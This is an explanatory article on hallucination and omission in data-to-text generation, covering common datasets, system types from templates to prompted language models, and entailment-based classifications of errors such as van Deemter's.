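# Hallucination in data-to-text generation: what it is, how it is measured, and how it differs from fluency and BLEU scores

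## How systems turn structured data into text

Data-to-text generation is a form of natural language generation (NLG) that produces prose from structured input, called the source data, such as a table, a set of database records or a knowledge graph. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) describes weather forecasts, match reports, financial reports and health-care summaries as typical products. A system can make two basic kinds of error: hallucination, which is stating something the source data do not support, and omission, which is leaving out something it was supposed to state. Both are easier to study here than in most kinds of writing because the input is a finite list of explicit facts that a reader can compare with the text.

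### What the input looks like

Take a restaurant called Blue Spice, a name that Dušek and Kasner (2020) used for an example in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. Its record holds a name and four facts:

| Name | Type | Food | Price | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice | restaurant | Italian | low | riverside |

A person might describe this record as "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant in the riverside area." A human-written text paired with source data is called a reference text. Systems train on reference texts, and evaluators later compare new outputs with them. Even this simple sentence rewords its source, since the record lists the price as "low" and the writer chose "cheap".

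The same record can also take the form of triples. A triple is one fact written as subject, predicate and object:

```
Blue Spice | type | restaurant
Blue Spice | food | Italian
Blue Spice | price | low
Blue Spice | area | riverside
```

Triples can form a chain. In an example input from *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023), one triple links the astronaut Alan Bean to the Apollo 12 mission, and another links Apollo 12 to its operator, NASA. A box score, the table of statistics for a basketball game, also breaks down into three-part facts. Each cell gives an entity, a type of statistic and a value, such as Tyler Johnson, points, 27. A box score contains many more facts, however. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) count an average of 628 records per game.

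A language model reads text, so a developer has to flatten the structure into a string. The lines with vertical bars above are one usual format. Another puts each value in brackets after its attribute:

```
name[Blue Spice], type[restaurant], food[Italian], price[low], area[riverside]
```

Writing the data as a string involves some small decisions that don't change the facts. Source data are usually an unordered set, but a string needs an order, and *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* (2022) treats the order of the triples as a free choice. One team in the E2E challenge, a competition in generating restaurant descriptions, shuffled the attributes during training to make its system more robust, according to the final report, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019). *Step-by-Step*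 (2019) splits run-together predicate names into ordinary words, so that "birthPlace" becomes "birth place".

### Expressing everything or choosing what to say

Content selection is deciding which parts of the source data a text should mention. In some tasks this is done in advance, so the input contains exactly the facts the text should express, and the system only has to put them into words. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, built the WebNLG dataset this way. They asked crowd workers whether each text contained "all and only the information from the data".

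Other tasks give the system far more data than a readable text could hold. Wiseman and colleagues ran an extraction program over human-written basketball summaries and matched about 13 records per summary, out of 628 available. The program finds only around 60% of the records it should, so the true number is probably nearer 20.

This difference determines whether an omission counts as an error. Suppose the record includes a price, but the system writes only "Blue Spice is an Italian restaurant in the riverside area." If the task was to express every fact, the text is wrong because it omits the price. If the task was to select what a diner would want to know, omitting the price may be a poor choice or a good one, and the record alone isn't enough to decide which. Writing that Blue Spice is in the city centre would be an error under either task because it contradicts the record.

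An evaluator who checks for omissions needs to know what the text was required to include. Dušek and Kasner designed an automatic check that runs from text to data and from data to text, and they restrict it to tasks without content selection. When the system has to choose which facts to include, they say an evaluator can either check only for hallucinations or, if someone has explicitly marked the chosen facts, run the two-way check against those facts alone.

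It is not always clear whether a task includes content selection. *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017), which introduced the restaurant data for the E2E challenge, says that the task requires content selection because crowd workers could skip values they thought unimportant. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) says that generation for dialogue systems does not involve content selection. The 2019 report says that the workers were asked to express every attribute but were not penalized for skipping one, and that most competing systems tried to express them all. A text that omits the price is therefore faulty if the task is to express every attribute, but acceptable if the task includes content selection.

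### Five datasets

Research on hallucination often uses the same five datasets. Osuji and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found WebNLG and E2E in 24 each, WikiBio in 15, RotoWire in 14 and the newer ToTTo in 4. When judging errors, the origin of each dataset's reference texts matters most.

**WebNLG** pairs sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, with short texts written by crowd workers. The workers first wrote sentences for single triples, then merged these sentences to cover larger sets. Other workers reviewed the merged texts, and Gardent and colleagues removed any text that got three negative answers out of five on fluency, content or grammar, which amounted to 8.7% of the corpus.

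**E2E** pairs 6,039 restaurant records, similar to the one for Blue Spice, with 51,426 reference texts. Crowd workers wrote these from the data too, about 80% of them from a written list of attributes and the rest from pictures with icons on a map. In a sample of 50 pairs, Dušek and colleagues still found 11 texts with something missing and 9 with something added. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints one reference that mentions "Tuscan Beef" at £10.50, although the record lists only English food and a cheap price range.

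**WikiBio** pairs 728,321 Wikipedia infoboxes, the fact tables beside biographical articles, with the first sentence of the same article. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) introduced the dataset in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* and collected the sentences automatically. The sentences often contain information missing from the infobox, because Wikipedia editors did not write them to describe it.

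RotoWire pairs about 4,900 basketball box scores with game summaries that average 337 words. Professional writers produced the summaries for fantasy basketball fans, and Wiseman and colleagues later collected them. Because the writers drew on more than the statistics, *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) removes the parts of the summaries that the box scores do not support.

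ToTTo pairs a Wikipedia table, in which annotators have highlighted certain cells, with one sentence about those cells. The median table has 87 cells and the median selection has 3, so the annotators have already done much of the content selection. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) had annotators edit existing Wikipedia sentences until the table supported what was left, so the references fall between collected text and text written from the data.

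### From templates to prompts

The earliest systems relied on rules. In the classic design, a pipeline of separate modules selected the content, put it in order, grouped it into sentences, chose words and referring expressions, and produced the final text. A simpler device is the template, a sentence with slots:

```
[name] is a [price] [food] [type] in the [area] area.
```

Filling the template from the record gives "Blue Spice is a low Italian restaurant in the riverside area." The facts are right but the wording is awkward, so the template writer adds a rule that turns "low" into "cheap", and then another rule for the next awkward value. Because each slot takes its value from the data, template systems rarely omit or invent values, a property Osuji and colleagues call built-in faithfulness. But the prose suffers, and someone has to write new templates for every domain. The rule-based system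 in *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* made one sentence per triple, and the judges of the 2020 WebNLG challenge put it in the second and third groups for text structure and fluency.

Templates guarantee the accuracy of the slots but not of the fixed words around them. Wiseman and colleagues wrote a template system for RotoWire as a baseline, and its closing sentence always says that one team will next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other will play away against the Bulls, regardless of the actual schedule. Their extraction program still rated 99.3% of the system's records as correct, apparently because it extracts statistics such as points and rebounds but not upcoming opponents.

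Trained neural models replaced the hand-written rules with examples. Such a model generates a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word, given the source data and the words so far:

P(text | data) = P(w₁ | data) × P(w₂ | w₁, data) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}, data)

Here w₁ to w_T are the words of the text. Training adjusts the model to make the reference texts more probable. Nobody has to mark which word expresses which fact, so the method scales to hundreds of thousands of biographies. The model therefore also learns whatever its references contain, including a price of £10.50 that is not in the record.

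Neural systems made the text more fluent but less factually reliable. On RotoWire's test set, 71.8% of the records extracted from the best neural model's summaries were correct, compared with 99.3% for the template system. Yet the neural model scored more than twice as high on BLEU (14.49 against 6.78), which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. One of its summaries reported that the Rockets had out-rebounded the Rockets, and added a victory "in front of their home crowd" that had no basis in the box score. In the 2017 WebNLG challenge, according to *Step-by-Step*, a neural system also did best on the automatic measures, while a grammar-based one did best with human judges.

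Omission became a separate problem because a plain neural model has no mechanism for ensuring that it uses every attribute in the input. Most neural entries in the E2E challenge added such a mechanism. The most common kind generates several candidate texts, checks each for the input attributes, and ranks lower those that omit any. Other entries let the model copy words directly from the input, which mainly helps with names absent from the training data.

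Around 2020, developers began to take models already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tune them, or train them further, on pairs of data and references. *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* does this with WebNLG, feeding in the triples as text. Parikh and colleagues found that the strong neural models of 2020 still often produced phrases the table did not support, even after training on ToTTo's cleaner, edited sentences, so noise in the references cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination.

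Large language models have made the training pairs optional. A user can paste in the triples with an instruction, such as the request for "a plain text description of this data" in the baseline prompt of *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025). (The main experiment in that paper goes back to rules, but language model agents write them instead of a human.) For short inputs the results are now very good. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues gave nine open-weight models sets of one to nine triples to describe in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. Another language model labelled the errors. In the group of models with over 100 billion parameters, it found hallucinations in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs and missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5%. The corresponding figures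 for the group of smallest models were 3.6% to 12.8% and 7.1% to 9.7%.

Those rates depend on the labelling model, which agreed well but not perfectly with human annotators. They also come from a task in which the system must express all of the few facts it is given, so they are a poor guide to performance on summarising a box score, where the system must choose which facts to include.

Unlike templates, prompted models can also introduce errors by drawing on facts learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately altered some of their triples, including one that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The instructions said to use only the input and keep every value exactly as given, but Llama 4 Scout, one of the mid-sized models, wrote 1620, the year the battle took place.

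## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as an omission

Researchers agree that a text about Blue Spice should match the Blue Spice record, but they classify mismatches differently. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 studies in which people checked texts for hallucinations, found no consistent definition of the term. Most definitions that are exact enough to apply to a single sentence rely on entailment, a concept from logic.

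### Entailment

One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant" entails "Blue Spice is a restaurant", because every cheap Italian restaurant is a restaurant. The shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, since a restaurant can be expensive or serve Korean food.

To compare a record with a text, an evaluator can treat the record as one long statement that joins all its facts with "and". In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and x for Blue Spice, the record looks like this:

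```
type(x) = restaurant ∧ food(x) = Italian ∧ price(x) = low ∧ area(x) = riverside
```

Logicians write A ⊨ B for "A entails B". If record ⊨ text, the text must be true if the record is true.

An evaluator can look for unsupported sentences one at a time, because a record entails a text exactly when it entails every sentence in the text. The evaluator can also look for missing facts one at a time, because a text entails a record exactly when it entails every fact in the record. However, the evaluator has to check each fact against the whole text, because a writer may spread one fact over two sentences.

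A sentence can mention only things that are in the data and still not follow from them. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four language models write statements about small tables, using words such as "all", "no" and "most". These words have exact conditions. "Most R are S" is true when more than half of the Rs are also Ss:

most(R, S) ⟺ |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

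One table lists 15 patients, six of whom have arthritis. A model wrote that most arthritis patients are non-smokers, which is true because four of the six don't smoke. It also wrote that all patients aged 70 or older have cholesterol above 230. Age and cholesterol are both columns in the table, but the statement is false because one 76-year-old has a level of 179. All the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, referred only to things in the table, but only 48.7% passed the check for truth. Some of those failures may be errors in the checking, since each model also wrote the code that checked its own statements.

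### Three existing schemes

Dušek and Kasner test entailment in both directions. They count a hallucination if the data do not entail the text, and an omission if the text does not entail the data. The two tests give four possible results: no error, an omission, a hallucination, or both. In one of their examples, the data state that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area. The text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This text has both errors, because the data include nothing about children and the text leaves out that Blue Spice is a pub.

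Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, look only at what the text states and divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their examples, a record gives a hotel's name, Pickwick, and its price range, moderate. A text that puts the hotel in a high price range contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a text that puts it in San Diego contains an extrinsic one. In another example, a basketball table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing their record as "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, since the table covers no earlier games.

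The survey's general definition of an extrinsic hallucination, text "neither supported nor contradicted" by the input, is more useful than the one in its chapter on data-to-text generation, which is extra information "irrelevant to the input". The chapter's definition doesn't fit the survey's own example, a winning streak mentioned in a report on a basketball game. The streak is relevant to the report, and the only problem is that it can't be confirmed from the table. Ji and colleagues also point out that an extrinsic hallucination may be true. Their scheme has no category for omissions.

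The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction still appears in recent work. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) describes it in a review of earlier research. *Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), which deals with language models that answer questions from a set of documents, uses "extrinsic" differently, for output that has no basis in the model's training data or in knowledge of the world. It also counts "fact omission", a failure to present something the documents support, as one kind of hallucination. A hallucination rate under that definition can include omissions, so it isn't comparable with a rate based on Ji and colleagues' definition.

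Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, sort errors by the kind of wording that is wrong. They illustrate their categories with a short report on a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns:

| Category | Example from the report | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | the Grizzlies led the first half 59-42 | the score was 46-52 |
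| Name | Monday | the game was on a Wednesday (days count as names) |
| Word | the Grizzlies had a "strong" first half | they played it badly |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", just after a sentence on the Grizzlies' top scorer | Thomas played for the Suns |
| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points "on the season so far" | the available statistics don't give averages up to a particular date |

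A sixth category, "other", is a last resort. Thomson and Reiter kept the categories simple because some annotators had struggled to understand more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression". Annotators mark statements that are untrue in the real world, whether or not the data cover them. The scheme has no category for omissions.

Because this scheme assigns each error to particular words, annotators sometimes have to decide which words are wrong. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 and had 6. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" then contains either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, here the wrong name. That rule doesn't settle every case. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" can be corrected by changing either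 the player or the team. Testing for entailment avoids this problem because the sentence fails whichever word is wrong, but a developer can't tell from the result what to fix.

### Van Deemter's classification

The schemes of Dušek and Kasner and of Ji and colleagues both describe a logical relation between data and text. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, combines them into one classification, which comes down to three questions:

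1. Do the data entail the text?
2. Does the text entail the data?
3. If the answer to both is no, do the data entail that the text is false?

The third question is needed only when neither the data nor the text entails the other. If one entailed the other and also conflicted with it, it would contradict itself. If we set aside such inconsistent data and texts for now, the answers give five cases.

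The text "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant in the riverside area" is **well matched** to the record. The two entail each other, provided that "cheap" means the same as a low price.

The text "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant" is too weak because it leaves out the area. The record entails the text, but the text does not entail the record, because a cheap Italian restaurant could be in a different area, such as the city centre.

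The text "Blue Spice is a cheap vegetarian Italian restaurant in the riverside area" is **too strong**. Every fact in the record follows from it, but "vegetarian" does not follow from the record, because a restaurant could fit the record exactly and serve meat.

The sentence "Blue Spice is a vegetarian restaurant" is **independent** of the record. Neither entails the other, and they don't conflict, because a vegetarian restaurant could also be an expensive Indian one. "Independent" is a logical term here, so the two can still share information, such as the fact that Blue Spice is a restaurant.

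"Blue Spice is a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area" is **contradictory** if each restaurant has only one cuisine, because the record lists a different cuisine and no restaurant can fit both the record and the text.

Van Deemter then adds two special cases. A tautology, such as "Blue Spice is Italian or it isn't," is true in every situation. Every record entails it, so it is a text that is too weak. A self-contradictory text is true in no situation, so there is no situation in which it is true and the record is false. By the definition of entailment, it therefore entails every record, which makes it a text that is too strong and means that it technically omits nothing.

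Separating out tautologies and self-contradictions gives seven categories. Van Deemter's example of a self-contradiction is "a veggie steak restaurant", although a restaurant that serves plant-based steaks might fit that description. Thomson and Reiter give a clearer example from their basketball texts: "a commanding Game 1 loss to give the Suns a 118-0 record". A team that has just lost cannot have a record without losses. They considered a "nonsense" category for sentences like this but decided it would be too hard to define.

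The next table shows how each scheme classifies the five main cases. The Thomson and Reiter entries apply when the added or changed word is also false of the real restaurant.

| Text | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter | Van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts | no error | no error | no error | well matched |
| Area left out | omission | no category | no category | too weak |
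| "Vegetarian" added | hallucination | extrinsic | wrong word or not checkable | too strong |
| Only "a vegetarian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | wrong word or not checkable | independent |
| "French" instead of "Italian" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | unclear | contradictory |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the last two texts the same label, although the record contradicts only one of them. Ji and colleagues' scheme separates those two but gives the same label to the text that adds "vegetarian" and the text that says nothing besides that, although only the longer one tells a diner the cuisine, price range and area. Van Deemter objects to merging errors like these because they would carry different risks in real use.

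Thomson and Reiter's categories divide errors differently from all of these distinctions. Van Deemter at first lists no category in their scheme for a text like the French one, but then says in a footnote that it could count as a wrong name. Thomson and Reiter's definition of a wrong word, which covers any incorrect word that is neither a number nor a name, seems to fit just as well.

### Hard cases

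Numbers make the logical relations easier to see, because each statement picks out a range of values. One statement entails another when its range lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose that the weather data contain a single fact, that the temperature is above 22°C. Van Deemter considers four texts:

| Text | Do the data entail it? | Does it entail the data? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 21 | yes | no (it could be 21.5) | too weak |
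| above 23 | no (it could be 22.5) | yes | too strong |
| below 25 | no (it could be 26) | no (it could be 20) | independent |
| below 22 | no | no | contradictory |

"Above 21" is an omission and "above 23" is a hallucination, although each is one degree off. The omission is unusual because the text mentions the only fact in the data, but less precisely. Under the entailment definition, omission therefore covers any loss of information, including rounding to a weaker claim that the data still support. "Below 25" is independent because the ranges overlap without either containing the other. The same is true if the data give a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees and the text says it is between 25 and 35.

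Van Deemter assumes that Thomson and Reiter would mark all four texts as number errors. That is doubtful for "above 21", because their annotators mark what is untrue, and "above 21" is true whenever the data are correct. They would also accept "below 25" on a day when the temperature was 24.

Calling "a cheap French restaurant in the riverside area" a contradiction assumes that a restaurant can't serve both French and Italian food, which isn't in the record. Plenty of restaurants serve both. If Blue Spice might be one of them, the text and the record could both be true and neither entails the other, so the text is independent rather than contradictory. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the hallucination changes from intrinsic to extrinsic.

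A developer's choice of notation can hide this assumption. The notation food(x) = Italian treats food as a function with exactly one value for each restaurant, so "French" has to be a contradiction. The triple (Blue Spice, food, Italian) has no such restriction, since a second triple could add French. Someone who knows the dataset may know that it allows only one cuisine per restaurant, but an annotator who sees a single record has to guess. Onderková and Dušek argue in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that judging faithfulness requires a complete set of premises, which is often unavailable, and that people fill the gaps with different assumptions.

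Another such assumption concerns facts missing from the record. Some databases treat anything they don't list as false. Under that rule, a restaurant with no entry for "vegetarian" isn't vegetarian, and adding the word contradicts the data. Most unsupported additions would then be contradictions, leaving few extrinsic hallucinations. Ji and colleagues' extrinsic type makes sense only if a fact missing from the data can still be true.

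Dušek and Kasner's scheme is less sensitive to these assumptions. The result is both a hallucination and an omission whether or not a restaurant can serve two cuisines, because the record doesn't entail "French" and the text that says "French" doesn't entail "Italian".

This double label is a problem because the system got only one word wrong. By writing "French", it added a cuisine that the record doesn't support and left out the one that it does. Likewise, "18-4" gives the Rockets a false number of losses and omits the true one. When the task is to express every fact, replacing any value with another counts as both a hallucination and an omission. If an evaluation reports separate rates for the two, each swap raises both, so a system that often swaps values can look as if it had two weaknesses. The text about taking children to Blue Spice gets the same double label for two unrelated faults,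 an invented detail and a missing one. Thomson and Reiter's annotators would mark "French" once, and Van Deemter's classification also treats the swap as a single error, a contradiction.

### When leaving something out is an error

Van Deemter accepts that his classification applies in full only when the task is to express all the information in the input. For summaries, where the system selects its own content, he keeps the requirement that the input entail the output. He writes that the reverse requirement, that the output entail the input, needs considerable changes because only the most important content should appear.

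One way to adapt it is to separate the full data from the facts that the task requires. Let D be all the data, D\* the required facts and T the text:

- no hallucination: D ⊨ T
- no omission: T ⊨ D\*

When the task requires every fact, D\* is the same as D, and these are Dušek and Kasner's original tests. Suppose instead that a restaurant guide must give each restaurant's cuisine and area, and may add other details. "Blue Spice is an Italian restaurant in the riverside area" passes both tests. "Blue Spice is a cheap restaurant in the riverside area" is true to the record but omits the cuisine. A text that gives the price as well as the cuisine and area is also correct, because the record contains the price. An evaluator who used only the required facts for both tests would wrongly call the price a hallucination.

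In practice, it is hard to know what belongs in D\*. The highlighted cells in ToTTo come close to a list of required facts, but RotoWire has nothing similar. Its human-written summaries show what one writer chose to mention, and another good writer might have chosen differently.

Without a list of required facts, an evaluator can still measure how much of the data a text uses. Eida and colleagues did this in a study where models chose what to write about tables. They measured coverage separately from truth, as the share of a table's rows, and of its columns, that at least one statement refers to. All four models covered at least 92% of the rows, including Llama 3.1 8B, even though fewer than half of its statements passed as true. High coverage is easy to reach because a single statement about "all patients" refers to every row, so a coverage score gives little sign of whether a text left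 out something its readers needed.

Whether a missing fact matters depends largely on what readers will conclude from its absence. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane. Listeners assume that a forecaster who expected one would have told them, so they infer that no hurricane is coming. If one then hits them, the forecast has misinformed them, even if every sentence in it was accurate. He expresses this in a logic of beliefs and intentions, slightly adapted from work by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig. In simplified notation, q stands for "there will be a hurricane", C(q) for "the forecaster tells the listener that q" and B for "the listener believes that":

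¬C(q) ∧ B(q → C(q)) ∧ q

In words, the forecaster does not mention the hurricane (¬ means "not"), the listener believes the forecaster would mention a hurricane if one were coming, and one is coming. The listener's belief makes the omission harmful. Most listeners don't expect a forecast to include every humidity reading, so they draw no conclusion when one is missing.

The same reasoning applies to restaurants. A diner who reads a description without a price will probably not conclude anything about the price. But suppose the Blue Spice record also had a field showing that the restaurant had closed down. Readers assume that a restaurant in a guide is open, so a description that left out this field would mislead nearly all of them. Both descriptions leave out one fact, and both are simply too weak in van Deemter's classification. They differ only in what readers expect, and the data don't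 include those expectations.

A text can also mislead through what it does mention. Van Deemter takes the term "half truth" from the same work on the logic of lying. In the example, a man boasts of his permanent job at a company without adding that the company is nearly bankrupt. His statement is true, but the listener draws a false conclusion from it, presumably that his job is secure. If a company's data included both facts, they would entail his statement, so a test for hallucination would find nothing wrong. In *HotelCheckSpan*, by Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, annotators mark errors in summaries of hotel descriptions as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. Hotel descriptions are advertisements, and the paper notes that the line between a factual error and an exaggeration is often subtle.

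### Limits of the classification

Van Deemter lists several things that his categories do not capture. One is how much information a text adds or loses. "Blue Spice is a restaurant" leaves out three facts and "Blue Spice is a cheap Italian restaurant" leaves out one, but both are classed as too weak. A text that contradicts the data can also omit facts, which the categories do not show. In his example, the record describes a cheap Italian restaurant. "A Norwegian restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" both contradict it, but only the first also omits the price. Checking the facts one by one partly solves this problem, because the evaluator can then count the missing ones.

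The problem gets worse as texts get longer. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found about 20 errors per basketball story. A single wrong score makes a whole story contradict its data, so nearly all such stories would fall into the same category, however much they differed in quality. For long texts, an evaluator needs to know how many errors there are and where they occur.

The categories also don't indicate how serious an error is. Van Deemter mentions systems that give treatment advice to doctors, where an evaluation would have to separate medically significant errors from the rest. Logic alone can't do that, because changing a patient's age from 46 to 47 contradicts the data just as much as changing the diagnosis does.

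Some evaluations add a simple scale of severity. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, six experts checked 100 outputs from each of three systems on WebNLG data. They recorded minor hallucinations, such as a typing error in a name, separately from major ones, meaning facts that the data did not support:

| System | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
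| BART, an older neural model | 22% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3, with a prompt | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Rules written by language model agents | 0% | 0% | 6% |

A single hallucination rate would have counted a misspelt name the same as an invented fact. This two-level scale is still crude because it classes every unsupported fact as major, whether it is a date of birth or a harmless adjective. It also does not grade omissions.

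The classification also does not capture relevance. Given the Blue Spice record, "the cat is on the mat" and "Blue Spice is a vegetarian restaurant" both count as independent, because the data neither support nor contradict them. Classical logic cannot express that the first is about the wrong subject. Van Deemter considers these limits acceptable as long as people who use the classification know about them.

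Vague words also make entailment hard to judge. If the data give a temperature above 22°C, it isn't clear whether "it's a warm day" follows. A strictly literal evaluator might mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a forecast as a hallucination because there are no walls in the weather data. A literal reading would also miss an error in the basketball report, where "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is acceptable on its own but misleading after a sentence about the other team. Van Deemter proposes that evaluators interpret each sentence in context, including its metaphors and implications, before they test for entailment. This makes the test more sensible, but it also makes the result depend on the evaluator's interpretation.

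In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to apply the seven categories in two data-to-text domains. They concluded that the classification is usable, but results varied considerably between the domains, and people often disagreed with the models. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), which includes this work, reports that the human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while the language models showed more promise.

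## Supported by the data or true in the world

The definitions based on entailment compare a text only with its source data, so they do not establish whether it is true. Van Deemter acknowledges that his own classification leaves out the real world. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source data, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. A text can have either property without the other.

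The two can come apart. The Battle of White Mountain took place near Prague in 1620. Suppose a record holds only the name of the battle and a date, and the date may be wrong:

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the data | The record gives 1620. Text: "The battle took place in 1620." | The record gives 2013. Text: "The battle took place in 2013." |
| Does not follow from the data | The record gives 1620. Text: "The battle took place near Prague in 1620." | The record gives 1620. Text: "The battle took place near Vienna in 1620." |

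Anything that follows from a record of true facts is also true, so a perfectly faithful system writes falsehoods (the top right cell) only when its data contain them. Unsupported text (the bottom row) can be false even when the data are correct, and the record can't be used to check whether the added location is right. A text can even be true because it contradicts the data, as when the record wrongly gives 2013 and the system writes the correct year, 1620.

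Evaluators disagree about which of these texts count as errors. Thomson and Reiter's annotators would reject the two on the right because they are untrue, while Dušek and Kasner would reject the two at the bottom because the data don't entail them.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that before calling a statement a hallucination, people should name the source of truth and say which source takes priority when sources conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true in the real world but contradicts the passage, so it is wrong only if the passage takes priority.

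Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that is false according to the chosen source, so a claim whose truth is unknown doesn't automatically count. If the source is the battle record, "near Prague" is unknown, so it is a hallucination under Dušek and Kasner's definition but not under theirs. An evaluator could make the two definitions agree here by treating the record as complete, so that any claim it doesn't support is false. Liu and colleagues treat a news article this way in their summarization example.

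Some classifications don't clearly separate unsupported claims from false ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) groups extrinsic hallucinations with factuality errors, as conflicts with outside knowledge. That doesn't fit "near Prague", which is extrinsic but true.

### Whether a true addition is an error

One reason to count true additions as hallucinations is that a reader can't trace them to the data. Suppose a patient's record lists the drug metformin, and the generated summary adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. This is probably true, since diabetes is the drug's main use, but doctors also prescribe it for other conditions. A doctor who reads the summary will assume somebody recorded a diagnosis. Ji and colleagues give tables of patient information as a case where tolerance for hallucination is very low.

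Another reason is that the system may be unable to distinguish its true additions from its false ones. *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View* (2021) describes a biography in which the neural model BART added that the man was buried in Oakwood Cemetery in Jackson, when he was actually buried in Hollywood Cemetery. The paper attributes the addition to training texts that contained unsupported details, rather than to any information the model had about him.

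An experiment by Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, points to the same conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5 sets of seven triples about a person. In 70 sets the facts came from Wikidata, in 70 they replaced the names and values with other real ones, and in 70 with invented ones. The model added unsupported information to 12, 10 and 9 of the texts, respectively. It often wrote that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. Since an invented person has no real relatives to recall, these additions look more like a habit of biographical writing than recalled knowledge. With only 31 cases in total, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

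For these reasons, some evaluators apply a strict rule. *SCOPE* (2025) instructs a language model acting as judge that every piece of information in a faithful answer must be directly inferable from the data.

This rule can penalise a better text. Someone reading about a battle would probably like to know where it took place. Van Deemter met a related problem in a pilot study of commercial advertisements. Some texts contained information that was missing from the input but highly probable given the input, and he leaves open whether this counts as hallucination. He also encouraged annotators to ignore claims like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court. He recognises that annotators are then judging whether the text is likely to be true instead of whether it follows from the data.

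*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) also makes an exception for reasonable inferences. To keep annotators consistent, it defines these as information absent from the triples but present in the reference text. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the verdict depend on what one human writer happened to add. A system that invented "Tuscan Beef" at £10.50 would not be counted as hallucinating under this rule, because one E2E reference mentions it too.

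The arguments for leniency show that some additions are harmless or helpful, but they don't give a system a way to include only those. If readers need the location of a battle, a developer can add it to the record, which makes a text that mentions it faithful. The practical solution for evaluators is to count the two kinds of error separately. *FreshTab* (2025), a method for testing systems on newly collected tables, has annotators mark facts that contradict the table as "incorrect" and facts that it neither confirms nor contradicts as "not checkable". A hospital could then add the two counts, while a travel site might care mainly about the incorrect facts.

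### Inference and vague words

Even a strict evaluator has to accept some statements that don't appear in any field, because they follow from the table. Parikh and colleagues give examples from ToTTo in which a writer has to count rows to get the word "six", or compare values to conclude that some of them are career highs. They also report that a model added words such as "first" and "winning", which sounded reasonable but had no support in the table.

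Most inferences also need a premise from outside the record. If K stands for the background knowledge that an evaluator allows, the test for hallucination becomes:

D ∧ K ⊨ T

D is the data and T is the text, as before. Everyone would agree that K includes arithmetic and the ordinary meanings of words. The hard cases depend on how much else K includes.

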